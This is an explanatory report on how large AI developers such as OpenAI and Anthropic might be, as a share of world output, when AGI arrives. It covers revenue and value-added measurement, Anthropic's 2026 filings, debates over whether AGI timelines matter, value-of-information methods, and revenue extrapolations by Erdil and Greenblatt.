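# How large AI companies will be when AGI arrives: forecasts and methods

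## How large AI companies are now, and how a share of output is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do about the same cognitive work as humans. Most AGI forecasts estimate the year it will arrive. A smaller number estimate what the economy will look like that year, and in particular how large the companies that build AI will be. These companies now account for about a tenth of a percent of the world's output, and by then their share could be the same, five percent, or half. The question is useful partly because companies count their sales every month, while there is no agreed measure of how near AGI is.

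In this report, "AI companies" means the developers of leading AI models. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude) earn most of their revenue by selling access to their models, and nearly all the usable figures are about these two. Google and Meta also build leading models, but they earn most of their money from advertising. If Google built the first AGI, a forecaster who counted all the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, would mostly be counting revenue from search ads.

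### Output, value added and revenue

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Final goods exclude those used to make other products, so a loaf of bread counts but the flour in it is not counted again. Gross world product is the GDP of all countries combined. A common round figure is $110 trillion a year, used in *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. The World Bank's figure for 2025 is $118 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

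A company contributes to GDP through its value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other companies. GDP is the total value added of every producer in a country. Revenue is a company's sales with nothing subtracted, so adding up companies' revenues counts some output more than once.

Suppose a household pays $100 for a tutoring app. The app's maker pays a model developer $60, the developer pays a cloud firm $40 for computing power, and the cloud firm spends $25 on chips. For simplicity, assume the chips wear out within the year and the chip maker buys nothing from anyone.

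| Firm | Revenue | Purchases from other firms | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application firm | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Model developer | $60 | $40 | $20 |
| Cloud firm | $40 | $25 | $15 |
| Chip maker | $25 | $0 | $25 |
| Total | $225 | $125 | $100 |

The household spent $100, and GDP is $100 higher. The revenues come to $225 because the $25 that ends up with the chip maker passes through the books of all four firms and counts four times. Had the customer been an insurer rather than a household, the cost of the app would have gone into the price of its policies, and anyone who included the insurer's revenue would have counted it yet again. (Real chips last for years, so national accountants treat them as investment, which matters for forecasts based on data-centre spending.)

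The actual industry is more complicated than the example. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their cloud customers, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic, and they also sell Anthropic the computing power that Claude runs on, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) describes. Part of a customer's payment can therefore go through Amazon to Anthropic and back to Amazon. Money also passes between developers. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and according to Mint these probably include rival labs that train their own models on Claude's answers. If those labs then sell the models they trained, adding up revenues across the industry counts some of that money twice.

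### Run rate, profit and market value

A fast-growing company's annual revenue is out of date by the time the company reports it, so people who follow AI usually quote a run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies a month of subscription revenue by 12, and adds the two, according to an unnamed source cited by Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews (quoted in Willison, 2026).

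When a company grows severalfold each year, its run rate (current sales, annualized) at the end of the year is much higher than its revenue for that year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a reported run rate of $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was $4.6 billion. If revenue grows smoothly by a factor *g* each year, the run rate at the end of December is *g* ln *g* / (*g* − 1) times the year's revenue, which is 1.65 times when revenue triples and 1.85 times when it quadruples. A forecast of "1% of world output when AGI arrives" could refer to the run rate in that month. If so, and if revenue is tripling each year, the company's share over the preceding twelve months would be only about 0.6%.

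Profit is revenue minus costs, so it depends heavily on which costs are counted. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). About $72.4 billion of the net loss was a non-cash charge. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and the value of what it owed the noteholders rose with the company's valuation. Neither figure measures a company's share of GDP, because value added includes the wages a company pays and profit excludes them.

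Market value is even further from output. It is the total price of a company's shares and reflects what investors expect the company to earn over its whole future, while GDP measures output over one year. When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, they opened at $111.50, which made the company worth about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives a closing price of just over $97. The company's value therefore fell by 13%, or roughly $260 billion, in a day, though the quantity of AI it sold barely changed. Dividing $2 trillion by gross world product gives 1.8%, but that ratio has no useful meaning.

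### What OpenAI and Anthropic sell

OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022, the year it launched ChatGPT, and passed $1 billion a year in 2023. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, an Epoch AI newsletter, You and Bye (2026) put the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. The combined figure therefore tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew in the first months of 2026 at a pace equivalent to 7.5 times a year. This growth has little precedent. Epoch AI searched the previous fifty years and found four US companies that had gone from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in revenue in three years (Moderna, Cheniere Energy, Uber and Google), and none that had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion as fast.

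Much of that series rests on press reports. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, gives firmer numbers. It is the prospectus that a US company files before selling shares to the public, and US rules require an auditor's report on its annual figures but not on its part-year ones. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. An amended version a week later added the third quarter of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives revenue of $16.96 billion for that quarter and $33.24 billion for the first nine months. The third-quarter figure is equivalent to $68 billion a year, which is consistent with the $65 billion run rate the press had reported for the end of July.

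The amended filing also showed that Anthropic's growth had slowed. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, after 144% the quarter before. Price cuts and discounts reduced the total by about $600 million. Still, four quarters in a row at 47% would multiply revenue by 4.7, the same factor by which the two companies' combined revenue grew in 2025.

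OpenAI has postponed its own listing to 2027, so its recent numbers all come from unnamed people, and they are hard to reconcile. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion at the end of September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story with one anonymous source, reports $10 billion in revenue for the third quarter. A $70 billion pace means about $5.8 billion in September alone, which would leave $4.2 billion for July and August together, or $2.1 billion a month, and OpenAI was already making more than that in the spring. Perhaps Mills's sources were counting something broader, such as signed contracts. The latest figure, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), is about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, and is much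 more consistent with the quarterly result.

Together, the two companies' third-quarter figures come to $27 billion, or $108 billion a year. This is close enough to the August estimate of $105 billion to keep using that estimate.

Anthropic and OpenAI book sales through cloud providers differently, which also complicates adding their revenues together. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through such a provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense (gross booking). For some partner sales, OpenAI records only the part it keeps (net booking). In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna traces the difference to which party counts as the principal in the sale and which as an agent. The principal controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product.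 Anthropic regards itself as the principal.

Hindustan Times reported that cloud partners accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that fees to its sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a tiny amount a year earlier. Subtracting that $2.7 billion from revenue of $16.3 billion reduces it by about 17%. The same correction in the third quarter would lower the two companies' combined annual rate from $108 billion to about $97 billion.

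### From revenue to a share

$105 billion is 0.095% of $110 trillion and 0.089% of the World Bank's $118 trillion. The share depends far more on which firms are counted and which economy they are compared with than on which of these two totals is used.

You and Bye cite an estimate by Exponential View, a technology newsletter, that the whole generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year as of June 2026, after removing double counting. That is 0.16% of gross world product. Every dedicated developer apart from OpenAI and Anthropic had a run rate below $1 billion at last report, so the tens of billions not earned by those two must come mostly from other kinds of firm, such as those that build applications on the models, and from large companies with AI divisions.

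Any of these shares is about three and a half times as large when measured against US GDP, which is roughly $31 trillion, instead of world GDP. The comparison makes some sense because both companies are American and US GDP includes what American firms sell abroad. But it also counts whatever the two companies buy from other countries as US output. Forecasts of "a percentage of GDP" that don't specify US or world GDP are therefore ambiguous by a factor of about three and a half.

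These figures are all revenues, but a share of output should be measured using value added, which Anthropic's filing lets us estimate roughly. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.95 billion on computing power and infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), most of it on training, research and internal use rather than on serving customers. Subtracting that and the $2.7 billion of partner fees from $16.3 billion of revenue leaves about $4.6 billion, or 28% of revenue. Subtracting smaller purchases too would lower the figure. However, statisticians would not subtract the wear on equipment that Anthropic itself holds, and they would add back some of the training spending because they treat research as investment.

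OpenAI's value added may be negative on the simple definition. Value added can also be calculated as staff pay plus operating profit plus depreciation. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relays a report, again from an unnamed source, of a $10.9 billion operating loss in the third quarter. Unless staff pay and depreciation exceeded that loss that quarter, OpenAI bought more from other companies than it sold.

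| What goes on top | Dollars a year | Share of world ($110 trillion) | Share of US (about $31 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, rough value added, first half of 2026 doubled | $9 billion | 0.008% | 0.03% |
| Anthropic, revenue, first half of 2026 doubled | $33 billion | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, revenue in 2025 (OpenAI's as projected) | $18 billion | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, run rate, August 2026 | $105 billion | 0.1% | 0.34% |
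| Generative AI as a whole, run rate, June 2026 | $175 billion | 0.16% | 0.56% |

The smallest and largest entries differ by a factor of about seventy, though all describe the same industry within two years. Most forecasters use something like the fourth row, revenue divided by gross world product, because the data exist. That is defensible as long as nobody reads the result as a share of GDP. On Anthropic's numbers, revenue overstates that share by a factor of three or four. These measures also leave two harder questions open: how to count a model that improves while its price falls, and how much of the benefit from AI goes to its buyers rather than its sellers.

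The definition of AGI can affect a forecast of AI companies' share of output as much as how that share is measured. If AI revenue tripled every year from today's 0.1% of world output, a pace that You and Bye use in a calculation they call very naive, the share would be 0.9% after two years and 8% after four. One forecaster might count a system as AGI once it passes expert-level tests in most professions, and expect that in two years. Another might also require it to hold down a remote job for months without supervision, and expect that in four. They could agree about every future model and sale and still give shares at AGI that differ by a factor of nine. Some definitions also require AI to earn a set sum or do a set fraction of paid work, so a forecaster who adopts one has already assumed a good part of the share.

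## Which questions about AGI matter besides the year it arrives

In the summer of 2022, several labs had just shown unexpectedly good image and language models, and many users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with a strong interest in risks from AI, were wondering whether to expect AGI sooner. On July 3, Miles Brundage (2022), who did policy research at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* that they were probably putting too much effort into working out when AGI would arrive. He guessed that people had already spent at least dozens of working years on the question, possibly hundreds or thousands.

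Brundage had worked on forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and he agreed that they bear on careers, research and policy. But he thought that more of this work would bring little further benefit.

In his account, early forecasters wanted to inform decisions and to persuade people that AGI was a reasonable thing to talk about. By 2022 they had largely achieved the second aim. Surveys showed that AI researchers considered AGI this century plausible, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook, had written a book that took it seriously. Slightly better evidence of the same kind was unlikely to persuade the remaining sceptics, and governments often act without a consensus anyway.

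Brundage doubted that even a correct forecast would do much to inform decisions. Between 2020 and 2022 he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images. They were right, but the forecast did little to prepare them. People still had to examine each system once it existed, deal with unforeseen risks, coordinate with other organisations and alert everyone who had ignored the forecasts. He expected AGI to be similar.

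He also thought that most useful actions are the same for any plausible date. Developers should assess risks more rigorously, competent people should join governments and companies, and legislators should start on serious regulation. He granted that AGI in one year would call for a different plan from AGI in a hundred, but said few people were choosing between those two. He considered his last two reasons weaker. In about a decade of AI policy work, he had seen few cases where a more confident date would have helped much, and he thought a movement that spends its time on speculation may lose credibility.

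Brundage also listed what would change his mind, including realistic cases in which two plausible dates lead to substantially different policies, and commenters suggested some such cases.

### Decisions that depend on the date

The arrival date matters most clearly when a lot of money is involved. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term effects of AI, pointed out that if the chance of AGI in the next ten years doubles, a funder should be willing to pay twice as much for a safety measure that is only useful if AGI arrives in that time. Funding a leading AI lab, buying chips or spending on US politics could each absorb billions of dollars a year, so whether such a project goes ahead can depend on that probability. The date also affects spending on other causes. If a technology will take 30 years to have any effect, and AGI has an even chance of arriving within 20, then AGI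 will probably arrive first and may well make the technology irrelevant, so the technology's expected value falls by more than half.

Individuals face a version of the same problem. With five years left, one AI safety researcher in the thread would scale up the best current methods, despite their flaws. With ten, the researcher would look for new concepts that others could scale up later, and with twenty, would put more effort into training people. The plan depends roughly on the ratio between dates, so it changes between 5 and 10 years but hardly at all between 20 and 25. Another commenter noted that policy careers tend to have their impact late, so they look worse next to technical careers if AGI is near.

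Brundage partly agreed. He accepted that funding a lab or buying computing power could depend more on the date than the policy work he had in mind did, and said he would include this as a counterexample if he rewrote the essay.

Seven weeks later, johnswentworth (2022) gave a firmer reply in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He estimated that a competent team could turn the best current alignment idea into deployed software within about 18 months. He concluded that until AGI is that close, researchers should keep looking for better ideas, whether they have ten years or a hundred. For decisions about whom to recruit and train, he argued, the date matters only if AGI is within about five years, because a newcomer needs roughly that long to become productive.

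He used the same reasoning to argue against buying up the world's chips. Chip makers would raise prices within months and production within about two years, and new companies would enter the market within about five. The purchase would be clearly worth considering only if AGI were likely before then.

This was a good reply in 2022, when, as johnswentworth noted, most forecasters were very confident that AI would not take off in the next 18 months, but it is weaker now. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks a milestone called the automated coder, meaning AI that a leading company would keep over its human programmers if it had to choose. In 2026 one of the group's forecasters put the chance of this by January 2030 at 60%, lowering the 70% his model gave. An automated coder is not AGI, but anyone who finds that forecast credible is close to or inside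 the five-year window in which, by johnswentworth's own argument, the date matters.

Brundage later changed his mind too. A copy of his essay on LessWrong, a related forum, opens with a notice that the poster no longer stands by it, but the user who shared the essay there probably wrote that notice, not Brundage. The copy is a link post, which is how users share articles published elsewhere. The notice also withdraws an endorsement of "Ajeya's report", apparently Ajeya Cotra's well-known forecast of AI timelines, which Brundage's essay never names.

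Brundage changed his mind in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he still thought that many policies are right whenever AGI arrives, but he had come to believe that most policymakers will not act unless they see a situation as urgent, so if AGI is in fact near, somebody has to explain credibly why. He gave the example of COVID, which arrived after many warnings about pandemic preparedness. On this view, the date matters largely because of its effect on politicians, so the state of politics is worth forecasting too.

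### Three questions about the world at AGI

A commenter under the 2022 essay had already suggested forecasting politics. The commenter agreed with Brundage and asked what the world will look like when AGI arrives, by whatever definition the forecaster uses. The commenter wanted to know what fraction of GDP AI companies will make up, how big AI will be as a political topic, and what the public will think. The commenter did not explain why these questions were worth asking, but each answer would change some decisions.

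AI companies' revenue as a share of world GDP when AGI arrives affects how much warning governments get. Suppose legislators start working seriously on AI when that share reaches 1%. With revenue tripling every year, that is about two years away. They would then have roughly 18 months to finish if AGI arrives when the share is 5%, but would not have started if it arrives at 0.5%. A government that expects a small share at AGI should therefore tie its rules to tests of what AI models can do, because a revenue threshold would trigger them too late.

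AI companies' share of world output also limits how much governments could raise by taxing them. At today's share of 0.1%, a 10% levy on their revenue would raise about $11 billion a year worldwide. If the share were 5%, the same levy would raise $550 billion, assuming it did not reduce sales. In 2024 Brundage asked how a "robot tax" would compare with a tax on computing power or a value-added tax on AI. He also raised the option of changing other taxes instead of creating a special AI tax, if income from capital pulled far ahead of income from labour. A small share favours this last option, because if AI is doing a great deal of valuable work while its developers are still small, most of the gains must be going to others and would not be covered by a tax on developers.

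Bargaining power between companies and states is harder to infer from AI companies' share of world output. Five percent of world output is $5.5 trillion, or about 18% of US GDP. Companies with sales on that scale could pay for many of their own data centres, and a government that shut down one of these companies would disrupt a large part of the economy. At 0.1%, a shutdown would barely affect GDP, and a developer that loses money depends on investors, whom a government can discourage. However, a small company with the first AGI could still have bargaining power that its revenue doesn't reflect, because a government might badly want the technology for military reasons.

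The share and the date are related. Someone who is certain that revenue will triple every year can calculate either from the other. For example, a 5% share would mean AGI in about three and a half years. Forecasting the share adds information only because nobody is certain how fast revenue will grow or how closely it will follow what AI can do. Some forecasters assume a share and solve for the date.

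**AI as a political topic.** How governments can respond to AGI depends partly on how much attention voters and politicians are giving AI when it arrives. If few politicians care about AI then, officials will mostly have to rely on powers they already hold. Brundage was interested in such powers for a similar reason. He thought dozens of companies would have dangerous systems within a few years, which leaves little time to set up new institutions. If AI is a leading issue by then, legislatures can pass new laws, but the parties may already have taken opposing sides. Someone who expects AI to get little attention should draft rules that an agency could adopt under existing law, while someone who expects it to get a lot should look for supporters in several parties before the parties take sides.

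Forecasters have found it difficult to predict how salient AI will be to the public. When the AI Futures Project compared *AI 2027* with events in 2026, it estimated that the world was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Its largest error was on public salience, as the survey it had chosen to measure this showed no progress. The forecasters still had the impression that AI was much more salient than a year earlier and wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure.

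Surveys that ask people to name the country's most important problem can miss growing concern about AI, because AI can move from tenth place to third on most people's lists without changing the result. Counting new laws or campaign spending would avoid this problem but create others, since a well-funded industry can spend heavily on an issue that few voters notice. A forecast of how big AI will be as a political topic therefore needs a measure chosen in advance, as a forecast of GDP share does.

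Governments can also take an interest in AI without giving much attention to AGI. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the US government's annual economic report, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aim to build AGI or superintelligence. The chapter calls the implications an important subject for further study, then mostly sets them aside and analyses narrower AI. If the officials who write about AI's economic effects are still focusing on narrower AI shortly before AGI arrives, strong general interest in AI may not have prepared them for it.

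Politics also affects the date. The AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Its forecasters had not been clear about this before, and some had been assuming the opposite of what their published materials implied. To predict when AGI will actually arrive, a reader has to combine such a forecast with one of how governments will respond, which depends partly on salience.

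**What the public thinks.** The public's influence on AI policy depends on both its opinion of AI and the issue's salience, meaning how highly people rank AI among their concerns. A large majority might want strict limits on AI, but if they rank it twentieth, politicians can ignore them without losing seats. If the same majority ranks AI second, a government could probably impose a costly measure such as a pause in development. If the public instead favours AI and ranks it high, a pause would be very hard to sustain, and safety advocates would do better to ask for measures that users barely notice, such as testing before release.

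Public opinion also affects what happens to the benefits. Brundage thought that within years rather than decades, AI might make it easy to retire early with a high standard of living, if governments distribute the gains fairly. He did not think societies were politically or culturally ready for this. A government planning for widespread automation would want to know whether people would welcome an income without a job or prefer policies that keep them employed.

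### Other candidates

Takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, is probably the best-known alternative to the arrival date. One commenter on Brundage's essay suspected that it deserved more work than the date because fewer people were studying it. In a Metaculus question of this kind, *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world*, 69 forecasters estimate that 3.35 years will separate AGI from the first year in which world output is 25% above every previous year. They can hold that view whether they expect AGI in 2028 or 2060.

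The number of leading developers also matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described one extreme in 2014, a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could dominate the world. Brundage's 2024 prediction of dozens of companies with dangerous systems is close to the other extreme. A government can negotiate with two companies and put inspectors in both. With dozens, it cannot rely on personal contact with every chief executive, so it needs general laws and probably some control over computing hardware. The number of developers also affects the GDP share, since more competition usually means lower prices.

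johnswentworth wanted people who forecast dates to ask directly which kind of AI system will take off first. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a particular neural network design. Daniel Paleka, replying to him, observed that methods for understanding the inside of a transformer might fail completely on another design, so the answer should influence which safety research gets done. Another commenter, Adam Jermyn, defended date forecasts on the grounds that a longer wait leaves more time for somebody to invent a new design. There is a risk in studying this question, too. Thane Ruthenis warned that evidence about which designs will succeed is also advice to AI companies on how to build them.

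Forecasters can also predict when narrower capabilities than AGI will arrive. A commenter who had worked on neural networks since the late 1980s wanted to know when cheap drone swarms will be able to assassinate heads of state, and when fake video will be good enough that soldiers cannot trust orders from their commanders. These forecasts are easier to act on than a date for AGI because each threat calls for a specific defence.

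### Testing whether a question matters

Forecasters could easily keep adding questions to this list, so they need a way to choose among them. The Forecasting Research Institute has a method called conditional trees. Researchers start with an outcome that people care about but cannot observe for a long time, such as a catastrophe caused by AI. They ask experts which earlier events would change their minds about how likely it is, and arrange these events as branches leading to the outcome. Forecasters then estimate how likely each event is, and how likely the outcome is with and without it. A question has a high value of information if learning its answer would, on average, change the final forecast a lot.

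A forecaster might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and think it equally likely that AI companies will or will not pass 1% of world output before AGI. If they do, she would lower her estimate to 6%, because governments will have had more warning. If they don't, she would raise it to 14%. These changes average to zero, as they must if her beliefs are consistent, so a useful measure of how much the question matters has to ignore their direction. One option is to square each change. Both are 4 percentage points, which gives 0.04² = 0.0016.

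The 0.0016 is how much she should expect the answer to improve her Brier score, which forecasters often use to grade themselves. The score is the squared gap between the probability they gave and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Learning whether the catastrophe happens would improve her score by an expected 0.09, so the question about AI companies provides a little under 2% of that improvement. If she would stay at 10% whatever the answer, the question would score zero.

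This calculation only deals with beliefs. She might do the same thing at 6% as at 14%, and then the answer would have no practical value. To measure this value, a decision-maker has to list the available actions and say how good each would be in each case.

In this simplified example, a government can either legislate on AI now or wait until AI companies are large, and the share at AGI will be either 0.5% or 5%. The payoffs below are invented and run from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

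| Policy | Share at AGI is 0.5% | Share at AGI is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Legislate now | 60 | 40 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 |

Passing a law now works tolerably in both cases, but less well at 5%, because legislators would have written it before they knew what a very large AI industry looked like. If they wait, they have time to write a much better law at 5%, but at 0.5% AGI arrives before they have passed one.

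If the government thinks the share has a 60% chance of being 0.5% and a 40% chance of being 5%, legislating now has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52, and waiting has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40, so it should legislate now. If it could learn the true share first, it would legislate now in the 0.5% case and wait in the 5% case, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 100 = 76. A perfect forecast of the share is therefore worth 76 − 52 = 24 points.

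Real forecasters make mistakes. One who names the correct share 80% of the time, whichever it is, would raise the expected payoff to 64, so her advice is worth 12 points. Following a forecaster who is right 60% of the time gains nothing over legislating now, because even when she predicts 5%, the government should consider the two shares equally likely, which gives both policies an expected payoff of 50. So an important question may not be worth studying if nobody can answer it accurately enough.

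The same method works for the year of AGI, with early and late arrival in place of the two shares. It also helps show where Brundage and Shulman disagree. Suppose legislating now would also score 100 at a 5% share. It would then be at least as good as waiting in both cases, so no forecast of the share could improve the decision. Brundage believed in 2022 that most AI policy choices are like this, with one option at least as good as the others whether AGI comes early or late. Shulman's examples involve large sums of money that are well spent if AGI comes soon but much less so if it comes late, so a good forecast of the date is valuable for those choices.

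## Extrapolating AI revenue to the wages of remote workers

If AI could do every job that people now do from home, its sellers might earn about as much as those workers earn today. On that assumption, forecasters can add up the workers' wages and extend the growth of AI revenue to estimate when it will reach that total. Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, used this method in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) and gave a median of about 20 years until AI fully automates remote work. That milestone is close to AGI because remote jobs consist almost entirely of cognitive work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the most obvious extrapolation of revenue gave about four years.

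Erdil chose to extrapolate revenue because the other trends looked worse. No benchmark measures whether AI can do a remote worker's job. The share of US income that goes to workers is relevant, but extending that trend would put AGI a century or more away. Many people extrapolate from how impressive the models seem, but nobody knows how impressive a model must be before it can replace an accountant.

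### The wage bill for remote work

Erdil starts with the United States, where workers receive about 60% of GDP. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. Multiplying the two gives 27.6% of GDP, which Erdil puts at $7.4 trillion a year. This implies a US GDP of about $27 trillion.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
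|---|---|---|
| US labour income | 60% of about $27 trillion | $16 trillion |
| US wages in jobs people can do from home | 46% of $16 trillion | $7.4 trillion |
| The same proportion worldwide | 4 × $7.4 trillion | $30 trillion |
| Fewer such jobs in most other countries | cut by a third | $20 trillion |

He multiplies by four because the US produces about a quarter of world output. The final cut is his judgement, with no calculation behind it. US GDP has since risen to about $31 trillion, but the unadjusted world total is still about $30 trillion (27.6% of $110 trillion is $30.4 trillion).

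Using the wage bill as a revenue target also assumes that AI firms could charge as much as the workers were paid. If competition drove the price of AI labour down to a tenth of the human wage, AI firms would earn $2 trillion for doing the same work.

### Three ways to extend Nvidia's revenue

Erdil extrapolates Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI and sells to AI developers, large technology companies and many other buyers, so its sales reflect more of the industry than any developer's do. It also publishes its accounts every quarter. Nvidia reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter to October 2025, up 62% from a year earlier, which implies revenue of about $140 billion a year in late 2024. That would have to double just over seven times to reach $20 trillion.

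Erdil considers three paths from there. If Nvidia's revenue grows at a constant percentage rate, doubling about once a year, it reaches $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023, its annualized revenue had risen by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, or $80 billion a year, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years. Erdil considers that far too pessimistic and thinks the most plausible path lies between these two, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

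On the straight line the growth rate halves with every doubling, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. With a 30% fall, each takes 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as long. If the first takes *T* years and each later one takes *k* times as long as the last, then *n* doublings take

*T* × (*k*ⁿ − 1) / (*k* − 1) years.

For *T* = 1, *k* = 1.43 and *n* = 7, this gives 26 years, of which the seventh doubling takes 8.5.

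Erdil says that the 30% figure affects the exact date but not his conclusion, because any slowdown would put full automation decades away. That doesn't follow from the formula, which gives about 10 years for seven doublings if growth falls by 10% per doubling, and 15 years if it falls by 20%. Seven doublings take two decades or more only if growth falls by about a quarter or more per doubling.

Some evidence supports a fall of that size. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an analyst who found no comparable companies with revenue above $4 billion and instead used data from the investor ICONIQ. Among fast-growing software companies with more than $50 million in revenue, growth rates tend to drop by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. Erdil's 30% drop is slightly smaller. However, the analyst admitted to "flying blind", since most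 companies in the data were tiny compared with OpenAI or Nvidia.

### Why growth might slow

The precedent Erdil uses is the dot-com boom. By his figures, the combined revenue of the world's internet companies went from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling every year on average. Growth then became about ten times slower. Internet companies still earn less than $10 trillion a year, and after inflation he counts at most two doublings since 2000. (US prices have risen by roughly 85% since then, so a total close to $10 trillion would mean nearly three. Growth collapsed either way.)

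The dot-com case is weaker evidence about growth at small shares of world output than at large ones. On Erdil's numbers, internet revenue doubled every year until it was over 2% of world output, which was about $34 trillion in 2000. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is about 0.1% of world output. If AI revenue followed the same course, it could still grow twentyfold before slowing, but it would then be far below $20 trillion.

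Erdil doubts that growth will speed up through a software-only singularity, which many people with short timelines expect. In this scenario, AI takes over AI research and improves itself rapidly without needing many more chips. His reasons are that research involves much more than writing code, that researchers also need computing power for experiments, and that many known software improvements only work at large scale. He calls these arguments "not very strong" and gives about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, software progress becomes ten times faster for at least a few months while the world's stock of AI chips no more than doubles. He does expect AI to speed up economic growth enormously, but only after it has automated much of the economy, which is too late to bring the date forward.

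Erdil's other argument for the 20-year estimate is about computing power. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks like those OpenAI's Deep Research does, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. If the advantage keeps shrinking as tasks get harder, AI may at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces. Erdil estimates that all human brains together perform about 10²⁵ operations per second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform 4 × 10²¹, about two thousand times less. He calculates that if chips keep improving at the present rate, spending $10 trillion a year on data centres would buy ten times the computing power of all human brains in 20 years.

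That $10 trillion is about 9% of today's world output, so the computing argument also depends on an assumed share. In early 2025 the AI industry took in about $10,000 a year for every H100 (a standard Nvidia AI chip) or its equivalent. Erdil noted that this figure had not risen since ChatGPT came out, although the models had improved dramatically. At that rate, $20 trillion in revenue would require two billion H100s, whereas the world then had a few million.

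Erdil gave full automation of remote work within ten years a probability of about 30%. He thought it would happen if revenue growth didn't slow at all, but that growth probably would slow.

### Greenblatt's version

Greenblatt accepted the $20 trillion figure but assumed that AI companies would receive about 10% of the value they create, with the rest going to their customers. AI that did $20 trillion worth of remote work a year would then bring its developers $2 trillion. He put AI companies' revenue in spring 2025 at about $20 billion a year and noted that it had roughly tripled every year for two and a half years. At that pace, revenue would take 4.2 years to grow a hundredfold, so he estimated that it would reach $2 trillion in late 2029.

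He made a similar estimate of when AI will contribute 20% of US GDP, or about $6 trillion. If AI adds ten times its revenue to GDP, the companies need $600 billion in US revenue. He assigned half of the $20 billion to the US. If that $10 billion triples every year, it reaches $600 billion in 3.7 years, in early or mid 2029. Most of the increase would come in the final year, when he thought US GDP would be growing by about 10%. With a multiplier of three or five instead of ten, the date is later by a year or less.

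Greenblatt did not trust the method much, and his probabilities were closer to Erdil's than the dates suggest. He thought there was about a 30% chance that growth would stay at or above this pace until revenue reached $2 trillion, and perhaps a 35% chance that revenue would exceed $600 billion before 2030. He also saw some chance that very powerful AI would arrive before it had produced enormous revenue. In his view, extrapolating revenue shows that a wait of under four years is plausible but does little to rule out a much longer one.

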